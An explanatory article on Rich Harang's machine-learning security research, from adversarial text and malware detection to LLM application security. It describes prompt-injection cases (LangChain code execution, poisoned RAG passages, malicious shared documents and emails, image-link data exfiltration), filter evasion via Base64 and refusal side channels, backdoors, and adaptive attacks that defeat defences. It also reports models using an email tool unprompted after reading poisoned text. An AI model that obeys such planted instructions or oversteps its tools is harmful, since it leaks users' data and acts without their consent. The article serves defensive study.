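# Rich Harang's work on machine learning security and LLM security

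## Harang's career and his research on machine learning for security

Rich Harang is a statistician and security architect who works where machine learning and computer security overlap. Since August 2022 he has been at the chip maker NVIDIA, where he works on the security of AI systems, especially large language models and the applications companies build around them. His best-known position is that nobody can fully fix prompt injection inside a language model, so the surrounding software has to treat the model's output as if an attacker had written it. He has made that argument at the Black Hat security conference, in a 2024 talk on language model applications and a 2025 talk on agents.

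Harang received a PhD in statistics and applied probability from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2010. This account of his later career is based on his curriculum vitae. He joined the U.S. Army Research Laboratory as a contractor in September 2011 and led a research team there from August 2014 to November 2016. He then became the third data scientist at Invincea, a security company that the antivirus vendor Sophos bought soon afterwards. By the time he left in April 2021, the Sophos data science team had grown from 3 people to 18, and he had led the development of seven machine learning models that ran on more than 100 million customer machines. He then spent a little over a year at Duo Security, where he worked on detecting suspicious logins. He is now a Principal AI/ML Security Architect at NVIDIA. He also contributed to the first version of the OWASP Top 10 for language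 models, a widely used list of security risks.

### Terms from the language model work

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text it starts from is the prompt. Harang (2024) drew this process as a loop in *Practical LLM Security*, the slides for the first of his talks mentioned above. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating until a stopping rule applies. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any supporting documents all enter the model in the same stream of text.

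An LLM on its own can only generate text, so developers connect it to other software. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding documents related to a question and adding them to the model's prompt before it answers. A tool is software that an application runs in response to a model's output, such as a database query or a web request. Sources from 2023 and 2024 often call tools "plug-ins". An agent is an application that uses a model's output as input to further model calls, or to trigger actions with the user's permissions.

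Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the model reads, such as a document or web page. For example, if an assistant summarises a person's email, anyone who can email that person can try to give the assistant instructions.

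Most of Harang's earlier research concerns classifiers, a simpler kind of model that sorts inputs into categories, such as malicious and harmless files. A malware classifier gives each file a score, and its operator picks the threshold above which a file counts as malicious. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong.

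### Army research: altered text and recognisable code

By 2016 researchers had produced adversarial examples mainly for images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Text is harder to attack this way because a word such as "good" can't be changed by a tiny amount. Harang and three co-authors, including Papernot and McDaniel, worked out how to get around this problem in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016).

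They attacked a recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running state from each step to the next. The attack requires the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that measure how strongly each part of the input affects each part of the output: J[i, j] = ∂f_j / ∂x_i, where x_i is the i-th input and f_j is the j-th output. The running state makes the network a loop, which cannot be differentiated directly, so they unrolled it into a chain with one link per step and applied ordinary calculus.

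The network classified film reviews as positive or negative and represented each word as a list of 128 numbers. For each word, the Jacobian shows how to change those numbers to make the current classification less likely. Usually no real word lies exactly in that direction, so the algorithm searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose difference from the original best matched it. The algorithm substituted that word and continued through the review until the classification changed. In one example, replacing the opening "I" of a scathing review with "Excellent" was enough.

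On average, the attack changed about 9 words in a 71-word review, and it fooled the network on all 2,000 reviews. But the network had trained on those reviews, and it was weak, with 78% accuracy on reviews it had not seen. The attackers also had full access to its internal parameters. Papernot and colleagues did not require the altered text to be grammatical, so a human reader would often have noticed something odd. The experiment does show that the image attacks can be adapted to text, and it provides a workable method for doing so.

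The second study, *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015), tested whether a programmer's habits remain visible after a compiler has turned source code into machine instructions. Compilation discards variable names and comments and often rearranges the program. The study used entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems. If each programmer had written a different kind of program, a classifier could have learned to recognise the task instead of the person. Harang was still at the Army laboratory when the first version circulated in 2015, and was at Sophos by the time the paper reached the NDSS security conference in 2018.

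They ran each compiled program through two disassemblers, which list its machine instructions, and a decompiler, which reconstructs something like source code. They extracted about 705,000 features from the output, such as short runs of instructions and fragments of grammatical structure, and used statistical filtering to reduce these to 53. A random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees that vote, then predicted each program's author. When trained on eight programs from each of 100 programmers, it correctly attributed a ninth program from each 96% of the time. Its accuracy was 83% with 600 programmers, and 65% with 100 programmers and only one training program per person.

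Accuracy fell less than one might expect under harder conditions. For 100 programmers, it was 89% with the compiler's most aggressive optimisation and 88% after an obfuscation tool had scrambled the code. Removing the symbol table, which stores names from the source code in the compiled file, lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. On real projects by 50 authors from the code-sharing site GitHub, accuracy was 65%.

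A replication has since weakened the headline result. In *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) reran the published code on contest entries chosen by the same criteria and got about 63% accuracy for 100 programmers. They traced much of the classifier's success to one of the disassemblers, which translates every byte in a file as an instruction, even stored names and messages. Caliskan and colleagues had known about this but reasoned that a statistical method might tolerate the noise. In the replication, however, 29 of the 33 most important features from this tool came from bytes that were not code, and some of them encoded source file names containing the author's username. When Ali and colleagues gave the tool only the code section, accuracy for 20 programmers fell from 82% to 68%.

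The two studies are not fully comparable. Caliskan's group had kept its dataset private, and the replication used a wider range of years and a different set of filtered features. Picking one of 20 programmers at random would succeed 5% of the time, so 68% suggests that some style survives. But anyone who quotes the 96% should also quote the 63%. The method may also have less personal style to detect now. Help Net Security's *Can your coding style predict whether your code is vulnerable?* points out that code written by LLMs tends to be uniform and free of personal habit.

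### Malware detection at Sophos

At Sophos, Harang worked on detecting more malicious Windows programs without giving customers too many false alarms. The usual method trains a neural network on millions of files, each labeled malicious or harmless. That label typically comes from combining the verdicts of many antivirus products into a single yes or no. Harang was an equal first contributor to *ALOHA* (Rudd, Ducau and colleagues, 2019), which set out to use the information lost in that step.

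Their network has a shared body, which turns a file's measured properties into 512 numbers, and several separate outputs on top. One output predicts the main label: malicious if at least five products flagged the file, harmless if at most one did. The others predict how many products flagged it, what each of nine particular vendors decided, and which of 11 descriptive tags apply, such as "ransomware" or "spyware". Each output has a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is, and training pushes down the combined total:

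L = L_main + 0.1 × (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_K)

They used a Poisson loss, a standard choice for counts, for the number of flags. If the network predicts an average of μ flags and the file received y, the loss is μ − y log μ, which is smallest when μ equals y. The extra outputs are needed only in training, so a vendor can remove them before shipping the detector, and they add no computation on the customer's machine.

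The almost 9 million training files dated from September 2017 to September 2018, and the 7.4 million test files dated from October to December 2018. Mixing the dates would have let a detector train on files newer than some of those it was tested on, making it look better than it was.

| Extra targets in training | Malware missed at 1 false positive per 1,000 harmless files | Malware missed at 1 per 100,000 |
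|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 13.6% | 57.3% |
| Number of products that flagged the file | 9.7% | 35.5% |
| Verdicts of nine vendors | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Descriptive tags | 12.5% | 32.3% |
| All of these | 7.8% | 26.5% |

The paper's headline result is a 42.6% relative reduction in missed malware at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The share of malware missed fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, so the detection rate rose from 86.4% to 92.2%. On the test set of about 5.76 million malicious and 1.61 million harmless files, the baseline would miss about 784,000 malicious files and the improved detector about 449,000, with roughly 1,600 false alarms each.

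Any additional task might have helped by keeping the network from fitting quirks of its training data. To check, Rudd and colleagues trained versions with uninformative extra targets, including near-random labels and a disguised copy of the main label, and concluded that the gains probably came from the information in the real targets. However, the main label and most of the extra targets derive from the same antivirus products, so some of the improvement may be in predicting the industry's consensus rather than in detecting malware.

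Other researchers could not easily check results like these because security companies kept their data to themselves. EMBER, the first standard public dataset for the task, had 900,000 training files and 200,000 test files. A basic classifier already scored above 0.999 on it, where 1 is perfect. The dataset was also too small to measure the error rates that matter commercially. At a rate of 1 false positive in 100,000, a test set of that size would produce at most two false positives.

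Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, released a replacement covering nearly 20 million files, collected between January 2017 and April 2019 by Sophos and the threat intelligence company ReversingLabs. For every file, the dataset gives pre-computed features, a malicious or harmless label drawn from several sources, the number of antivirus detections, and behavioural tags. It also includes about 10 million malware samples, which Harang and Rudd disarmed by setting two fields in each file's header to zero so that Windows won't run them. They left out the harmless programs because other companies own the copyright, so researchers can test new features on the malware but can't measure false positives.

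The data came with five neural networks and five sets of decision trees, each trained from a different random seed so that users could see how much results vary by chance. The neural networks did better. Harang and Rudd thought this might be partly because the networks were trained on several targets at once, as in *ALOHA*, while the tree software could handle only one.

SOREL-20M contains nothing newer than April 2019, and malware benchmarks have broadened since then. EMBER2024, released in 2025, covers six file formats and adds a set of malicious files that antivirus products missed at first.

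### Detectors that are unsure, and detectors that age

A score of 0.75 from a malware classifier can mean either that three quarters of similar files were malicious or that the classifier has seen hardly any similar files. Harang and Rudd (2018), in *Towards Principled Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Networks*, separated three sources of uncertainty. The model may be too simple or too flexible for its data. The data may be ambiguous, with malicious and harmless files that look alike on the available measurements. Or the file may be of a kind that was absent from training, which they called open set uncertainty. In that case, an ordinary network often gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

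Their approach estimates how densely malicious and harmless training files cluster around a new file, and treats the two densities as counts. It uses these counts in a Beta distribution, a standard statistical description of an unknown proportion, to produce a best guess of the chance that the file is malicious and a range of plausible values. For example, hypothetical counts of 3 malicious and 1 harmless give the same 75% estimate as counts of 300 and 100, but the range that holds the true value with 95% probability is about 29% to 99% for the smaller counts and 71% to 79% for the larger ones.

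Harang and Rudd trained the model on 3 million Windows files from January 2018 and tested it on 3 million from February. When they set aside every file whose 95% range was wider than 0.1, about 120,000 files or 4% of the test set, detection on the rest improved for both their model and a separate, conventional classifier. This suggests that the files they set aside were hard to classify in general, not just for one model. Using the conventional classifier's own score to set aside the same number of files helped noticeably less at low false positive rates.

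The method did worse at recognising wholly unfamiliar inputs. After training on handwritten digits, it scored 0.73 at telling digits from letters, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect result would be 1. Many of the mistakes were forgivable, such as taking a lower-case "l" for a 1. Still, the result is modest, and this is the kind of uncertainty that matters most when attackers keep producing new files.

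*Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, a 2018 Black Hat talk, examined how quickly they do so. Harang and Ducau (2018) collected 3 million Windows files for each of 16 months, from January 2017 to April 2018, and trained a separate model on each month's files. They then used each model to score the files from all later months. The models had a special output layer that gave high confidence only to files resembling the training data, so falling confidence measured how much the files had changed.

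The share of files that looked new to a model grew by about 1 percentage point a quarter, while the share that looked very familiar shrank by about 4 points. Harang and Ducau read this as malware authors retiring old programs faster than they invented new ones. The ransomware WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, fits that reading. Harang and Ducau reported in the slides that 56% of its samples already looked familiar to models trained before WannaCry appeared in the data, and that the models detected 99.98% of those familiar samples.

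Harang and Ducau warned that the rates had large error bars, and the rates are approximate for other reasons too. The monthly collections included harmless programs, which also change over time, and a file that is not new can still receive a low confidence score because it sits on the border between the two classes. Harang and Ducau also inferred that techniques for evading machine learning were not widespread. The confidence scores only weakly support that inference, since a malicious file built to resemble familiar harmless software could score as familiar.

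Both studies pair the classifier with other methods. In the 2018 talk, Harang and Ducau presented machine learning as a complement to signatures, the hand-written patterns of traditional antivirus software, which seldom raise false alarms but often miss new malware. The uncertainty paper proposes sending doubtful files to a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts a program's access to files, networks and other programs while analysts watch what it does. When Harang introduced himself at Black Hat in 2024, he listed among his work at Sophos "deterministic systems to compensate for ML uncertainty", meaning conventional fixed-rule software placed around a model because the model will sometimes be wrong.

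## Why Harang places the flaw in the application and not in the model

Developers have a further reason to put fixed rules around a model when it is an LLM, because an attacker may have written part of its input. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which includes Harang and attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, made this argument in its 2023 post *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*. The post gives its recommendations in the team's name, but Harang made the same case under his own name a year later in his *Practical LLM Security* slides.

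### Instructions and data in one stream

Most software can keep commands separate from the data they act on. With parameterisation, for example, a shop's program can send a database a fixed query containing a placeholder and, separately, the customer's name to fill it. The database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. An LLM has no equivalent because it receives instructions and data in one stream. NVIDIA identifies this lack of separation as the core issue in prompt injection.

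Harang illustrates the point with a harmless example. A user asks for a text to be translated into German, but the text is itself a request to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. The slides show three possible replies: the model answers 12, translates the request, or does both. All three are defensible because nothing in the input marks the request as either a command or text to translate.

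The next step concerns randomness. Because the software samples tokens at random, an improbable one will eventually turn up. If an unwanted output has probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An outcome with a 0.1% chance per run has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 runs. Once the model chooses a token, that token stays in the text and the model has to continue from it. In one of Harang's examples, a stray token turns "his" into "hising", and the model continues with "hising snakes, coiled in the shadows".

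Parts of this argument are out of date. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, although an attacker can then vary the wording of the attack instead. Newer models that work through a problem before answering can also correct an error after writing it. The slides also include the claim that LLMs "don't reason", which is hard to defend in 2026. But the security argument doesn't depend on that claim or on the randomness, because even a model that reasons well receives the attacker's sentences through the same channel as the developer's.

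Anyone who can add text to the prompt can influence the output. NVIDIA concluded in 2023 that prompt injection attacks "cannot be effectively mitigated", and that applications should treat everything an LLM produces as potentially malicious. Harang defines the attacker as anyone who can get content into a prompt, and tells developers to build any component that receives the model's output as if it were exposed to the open internet.

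The 2023 post also has a rule about permissions. Each call to an outside service should run with the lowest level of privilege held by anyone who contributed to the prompt. If permissions are sets, one way to write this is:

permissions of the call = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ

where P₁ to Pₖ are the permissions of the k contributors. Suppose a payroll manager asks an assistant to summarise an email from a stranger. The manager may read salary records and the stranger may not, so once the email is in the prompt, the assistant should not be able to read them either.

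Taken strictly, this rule would let an assistant do almost nothing inside a company after reading a random web page, because whoever wrote the page has no permissions there. NVIDIA accepted much of that restriction. In the post, it advises developers to avoid connecting LLMs to outside resources where they reasonably can, and says that a tool requiring authorisation should generally not run after any other tool has run. An agent designed to read a web page and then send an email from the user's account goes against that advice.

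### Three flaws in LangChain

The red team's evidence came from LangChain, an open-source library for building LLM applications. The team found exploitable flaws in three of the library's ready-made components, called chains. Each chain put the user's words into a prompt template, sent the prompt to a model, and turned the reply into a call to another service.

| Component | What the model's reply became | What an attacker could do | Status when NVIDIA published |
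|---|---|---|---|
| llm_math | Python code | Run code of their choice | Exploit fixed in version 0.0.141 |
| APIChain | A web request | Make the server fetch an address of their choice | Still exploitable in version 0.0.193 |
| SQLDatabaseChain | A database query | Run queries of their choice | Still exploitable in version 0.0.193 |

The maths component shows the mistake most clearly. It was meant to answer questions such as what the first six Fibonacci numbers add up to. The model translated each question into Python, and an interpreter ran the code unchecked, on the assumption that the template would keep the model to mathematics.

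A trust boundary is the line where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and must be checked. The design put the model on the trusted side of that line. But a user could type an instruction instead of a question and get the model to repeat code the user had supplied, which the interpreter then executed. The component lacked an adequate check at the boundary that mattered, between the model and the interpreter.

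A third party first publicly reported the maths flaw to LangChain on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. NVIDIA had found the flaw independently. LangChain did not fix it promptly, and at the end of March NVIDIA requested a CVE, an entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue of software flaws. The entry, CVE-2023-29374, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. NVIDIA reported the web and database flaws on 20 April. By the time NVIDIA published its findings, LangChain had removed all three components from its core library, though developers could still import them from older versions.

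The web flaw is CVE-2023-32786. The database flaw has two numbers. It is CVE-2023-32785 in the 2023 post and CVE-2023-36189 in Harang's slides, which credit a GitHub user, asimjalis, with also reporting it. Neither source explains the difference, but the most likely reason is that separate reports produced separate entries. Both numbers are useful when searching for the flaw.

None of these remedies involved changing a language model. The team ran its attacks on a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and expected them to work on other models with only slight rewording. The results are good evidence that the applications were badly designed, but weaker evidence that no model could ever resist such attacks, since later models may behave differently.

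### CVEs and jailbreaks

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, published in September 2025, argues that if the fault lies in the application, the CVE entry should be filed against the application. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The post proposes two tests for applying this definition to a model: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an entry would help users find and fix it.

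NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. When someone copies a model by querying it many times, the weakness is the unrestricted access or the overly detailed output. When loading a model file runs malicious code, the weakness is in the file format or the loading software, and converting the file to a safer format removes it.

The post compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends a database a series of crafted queries and extracts private data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault belongs to the application that exposed it to raw queries. The comparison is fair about blame, but it overstates what the application developer can do. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, but the red team itself says that an ordinary LLM has no equivalent, so the developer can only try to detect hostile text or limit the damage it does.

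The first test also depends on what the model's maker has promised. If a company sells a model as able to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and it obeys them, the model has arguably failed at its intended function.

Recent measurements support both sides on the second test. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models long command-line tasks, with hostile instructions planted in files, program output and similar places. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. A buyer would want to know about a gap that large, and "all models are susceptible" conceals it. But a success rate is a measurement, not a discrete flaw that somebody can patch. The weakness also appears to be general. In a 2026 competition, Gray Swan recorded 8,648 successful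 attacks out of more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and Nguyen and colleagues note that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data to make the model misbehave. The compromised weights are a specific file that people can identify and stop using, so an entry might help, although NVIDIA thinks checking where models and data come from would often work better.

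Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for doing more, because the CVE programme has focused on vulnerabilities and left out harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. These can go unnoticed for long periods, and defenders have no shared way to warn each other about them. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and cites no incident that a catalogue entry would have prevented. Still, the concern is reasonable and falls mostly within the exception NVIDIA already grants. The two companies disagree more about how much new infrastructure backdoored files require than about whether they should get identifiers.

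Some prompt injection CVEs have so far been issued for products. Glasp's *Indirect Prompt Injection* describes CVE-2025-32711, issued for Microsoft 365 Copilot after researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email could make the assistant leak company data without the recipient doing anything. The CVE was assigned to the assistant that had access to the data, which is consistent with NVIDIA's rule.

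Harang applies the same reasoning to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to violate its system prompt or bypass its guardrails, the filters that check what goes in and comes out. In a 2024 talk, Harang labelled it "Still not a security issue", but added "Unless you really squint hard". This is partly a matter of definition, because Harang treated ethics, fairness and trustworthiness as important subjects but not as security. Someone who gets a chatbot to be rude has gained no access to anyone else's data. If the same trick leads to a stolen file, Harang would ask why the application let the model reach the file.

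Google makes a similar distinction. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that the security firm Adversa AI had found a new jailbreak and could not submit it to Google, whose vulnerability disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The drawback is that some jailbreaks produce dangerous information, and people who find them still need somewhere to report them. This supports creating a separate reporting channel more than it supports calling every jailbreak a software vulnerability.

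### Defences inside the model

The strongest challenge to Harang's position comes from attempts to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) change the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token when it enters a model. Normally a token has the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE splits each document token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The application has to mark which text is data, which it can do when, for example, all emails count as data. The researchers then fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instruction-following examples that included no attacks.

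A follow-up experiment suggests that the rotation itself helps. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings of an instruction and left everything else unchanged, the model carried out the injection almost twice as often. But on one set of coding tasks, attacks on Llama 2 13B succeeded slightly more often with ASIDE than without it. Also, all the tests used single exchanges, where it is clear which text is instruction and which is data.

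*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) likewise traces prompt injection to the shared embedding. It compares the problem with the buffer overflow, an attack in which oversized input spills into memory and can run as code. Processors later gained the NX bit, which marks regions of memory as data that the processor must not execute. The paper estimates that mature defences against buffer overflows took about three decades to develop.

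The comparison also shows how far ASIDE is from a complete fix. An NX bit blocks execution, while a rotated embedding only marks a token as data, and the model has learned to act on that mark imperfectly.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, leaves the architecture alone and edits the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it reads. The method compares activations from episodes in which the model follows an embedded instruction with activations from matched episodes in which it resists. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, d. Whenever the model reads the output of a tool, the software replaces each token's activation h with:

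h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here α sets the strength of the edit and σ is the normal spread of activations along d. The rest of the formula restores h to its original length, so the edit changes only the direction of h. The edit applies to all tool output, so it doesn't need a detector, which an attacker could fool.

| Defence and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
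| ASIDE, BIPIA text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| ASIDE, BIPIA coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| ASIDE, StruQ-ID | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| ASIDE, StruQ-OOD | 45% | 36% |
| CounterSteer, attacks kept out of fitting, five models | 21–100% | 0–17% |
| CounterSteer, AgentDojo agent tasks, five models | 10–49% | 0.6–7.9% |
| CounterSteer, attacker who adapts to the defence, two models | 67% and 73% | 17.5% and 18.8% |

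The ASIDE figures are averages across its six models. CounterSteer's figures are more impressive, particularly because the models kept 93% to 100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks, though they lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the edited text. CounterSteer also stopped all 2,052 attacks replayed from an earlier contest among human attackers. It requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't add it without the provider's help.

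Russinovich also states CounterSteer's limits. In parameter manipulation, the model makes the call the user wanted but fills in a detail the attacker chose. CounterSteer resisted 13 of 18 such attacks. It does not cover delegated authority, where the user tells the model to follow whatever instructions a document contains. Obeying the document is arguably correct in that case, and Russinovich leaves the problem to systems that track where each instruction came from.

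*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such edits. A direction found for tool output had little effect when the hostile text arrived through the agent's stored memory. The paper recommends testing each model and channel separately, retesting after any change to the system, and combining the edit with other controls.

Earlier defences also looked strong when they were new. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) bypassed another eight, with success rates above 50% for each. CounterSteer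 did much better in Russinovich's tests, where adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 19% of the time. That figure is still a better guide to how it would fare against a determined attacker than its results on fixed attacks, the best of which are zero.

### How much reduction the argument can survive

Harang's design rule depends only on the claim that nobody has eliminated prompt injection, which the evidence supports. The 2023 statement that the attacks "cannot be effectively mitigated" is stronger. If it means that defences inside the model achieve little, CounterSteer contradicts it by cutting successful attacks by three quarters or more. Harang has praised one model-level defence, NXDirection, by Tamas Voros of NVIDIA, so his position evidently allows for such work.

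A lower rate still doesn't justify trusting the output. CounterSteer's lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo is 0.6% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that blocks an attack once may block it every time, so the true chance could be far lower. But sending 500 emails costs almost nothing, and an adaptive attacker would choose the messages more carefully. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what a single successful attack can do. It might be acceptable for an assistant that only drafts summaries, but probably not for one that can move money.

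Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would solve only part of the problem. An assistant that pays invoices and never obeys instructions found in a document must still read the account number from the invoice, and a criminal can send an invoice with the wrong number. The model would then follow the right instructions and still produce an output the attacker controls. Somebody has to check the number against the supplier's records, and the natural place to do that is in the software that makes the payment.

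## Securing applications that retrieve documents and call tools

An assistant that searches a company's files and calls other software has many more places where a check can be missing than a payment program that compares one account number with one record. Harang went through these places in his 2024 Black Hat talk, using cases from NVIDIA's work testing and securing dozens of LLM systems. He included only problems the team had seen in deployed systems. He gave no rates and did not explain how NVIDIA chose the systems, and he warned that RAG applications are over-represented because they are among the most common ones the team sees. The cases are therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but not a reliable guide to how often.

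Suppose an employee asks an internal assistant where to find payroll information. The application converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole question, and finds the stored passages with the closest embeddings. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer. The service may log the prompt and the answer, and the employee's browser displays the answer.

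### Who can write to the document store

Anyone who can add a passage to the document store can get text into somebody else's prompt. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* (2023) gives the example of an application that answers questions about people's favourite books. An attacker writes in its web form that *The Divine Comedy* is everyone's favourite and dismisses the other records. When somebody asks about a reader who liked Sherlock Holmes, the search returns both that reader's entry and the attacker's, and the model answers *The Divine Comedy*.

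The book attack works only if the search happens to pick out the planted entry. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, left less to chance. They wanted a single passage that the search would return only when a question contained a chosen trigger, such as a brand name. Simply repeating the trigger in the passage never worked, so they looked for a string of tokens that minimises

L = (1/n) Σ [ sim(p, qᵢ) − sim(p, qᵢ + t) ]

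where p is the poisoned passage, qᵢ is one of n ordinary questions, qᵢ + t is the same question with the trigger added, and sim measures how close two embeddings are. A low value means that the passage lies close to questions containing the trigger and far from the others. The passage also contains the attacker's instruction, which some models obeyed reliably only after the researchers added a second optimised string.

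Chaudhari and colleagues put one poisoned passage in a collection of more than 8 million, and it made four models disparage a named company, product or celebrity in 80% to 96% of tests. When they gave Llama 3 8B an email tool, it used the tool without any request from the user in up to 64% of tests. These were small models from 2024, tested with 25 questions per trigger, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. They also got NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which uses files on the user's computer to answer questions, to print the emails it had retrieved.

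Harang's team used a simpler method, silently sharing a malicious Google document with a victim, whose assistant then found it in a search. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) describes a similar attack by email, in which a message in the user's inbox takes effect when the user asks Microsoft Copilot about payroll. Copilot then asks for the user's password and links to a fake payroll site.

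Harang's main remedy is to control who can write to the store and, where possible, to fill it only with vetted, authoritative documents. He also suggests building separate assistants for common kinds of question, each with its own approved sources, and linking to the source documents so that users can check answers. As an extra precaution, he advises against off-the-shelf embedding models, presumably because an attacker can download the same model and test attacks on it. Avoiding them probably helps only a little, since the attack on ChatRTX worked even though Chaudhari and colleagues did not know how its search component was built.

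### Who can read from it

Companies often want an assistant that searches all their data. In Harang's experience, this is risky because people are terrible at setting and maintaining file permissions and RAG systems are very good at search. A salary spreadsheet that everyone at the company has permission to open may sit unnoticed for years in an obscure folder. Once an assistant indexes that folder, an ordinary question about pay can bring up the spreadsheet.

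The application can also introduce the error. It may use an account that can read everything to copy documents into its store, without copying the restrictions on each file. Or it may copy the restrictions correctly but update them too slowly when somebody loses access.

Harang recommends using the assistant to find badly secured files and removing messy sources until somebody has cleaned them up. The application also has to enforce permissions outside the model. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* (2023) warns that if the application identifies the user to the model only in the prompt, an attacker can use prompt injection to impersonate someone else.

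### Project X and the limits of filters

Some companies leave the sensitive documents in place and add a guardrail that blocks any mention of them. Harang's example is a secret "Project X", called Cassiterite in the demonstration. An employee asks about "project c" and then "project cass", and each time the assistant replies that it can find no such project. When the employee asks about "project cassiterite", the assistant says it can't discuss that. The refusal confirms the project's name and reveals that the company considers the project sensitive.

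If the filter refuses any question containing the secret name, an attacker with a list of 1,000 possible names could find it in about 10 questions. The attacker would include half the list in one question, see whether the assistant refuses, and then keep splitting whichever half contains the name.

Harang credits the idea to Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. They studied filters that stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. When such a filter blocks a passage, an attacker learns that the passage was in the training data. They used this to work out the cutoff date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and to extract private cryptographic keys from another model's training set. The method works even for keys the model has not memorised, which an attacker could not have recovered without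 the filter.

Users can also evade a filter by asking for the answer in an encoding such as Base64, so that the forbidden word never appears. Harang therefore treats guardrails as supplementary. He thinks they are useful for content moderation and for keeping well-meaning users on topic, but that the way to stop a model from leaking data is to keep the data away from it. If the store contained nothing about Cassiterite, the assistant could truthfully give the same answer for every name without a filter.

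Withholding data from an assistant stops unauthorized users from seeing it. But a payroll manager's assistant has to read salaries, and if it also reads a stranger's email, that email could contain instructions to leak them. In that case, the developer has to block the routes by which the data could leave.

### What the service logs

Logging is one of those routes, and it can expose data without an attacker. In Harang's example, he keeps notes on job interviews on his work laptop and builds a small RAG application to summarise them, using a model hosted elsewhere. The summary is fine, but the hosting service logs prompts and responses, so long extracts from the notes end up in a system whose administrators were never supposed to read them.

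Harang calls the risk from logging prompts and responses easy to fix. The best option is to log neither and, when another company runs the model, to have the contract forbid logging. The next best is to log only if users opt in, or to let them opt out permanently. He rates tightly restricted logs as only "OK", and giving the operations team all the logs as bad.

Following this advice makes some attacks harder to detect and investigate, which the talk largely leaves unaddressed. Elsewhere in the slides, Harang recommends watching for repeated identical queries, which can be a sign that someone is trying to copy a model or extract its training data. A team that keeps no text will struggle to spot these queries or to work out which document caused an injection. A reasonable compromise is to record which documents and tools each request used, along with a digital fingerprint of the query, and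 to give any stored text the same permissions as the documents it came from.

### What the browser displays

Many chat interfaces turn a model's output into formatted text with working links and images. To display an image, the browser requests it from its address, which can contain extra text. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the model write an image address on the attacker's server with part of the conversation encoded at the end. When the answer appears, the browser sends that private text to the attacker without the user clicking anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger publicised this method of exfiltrating private data in 2023.

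NVIDIA's team found a version that uses an ordinary link. A hostile document got past a filter meant to remove links and made the model produce a link containing information from the session. This version requires the user to click, but the link text can hide the real address.

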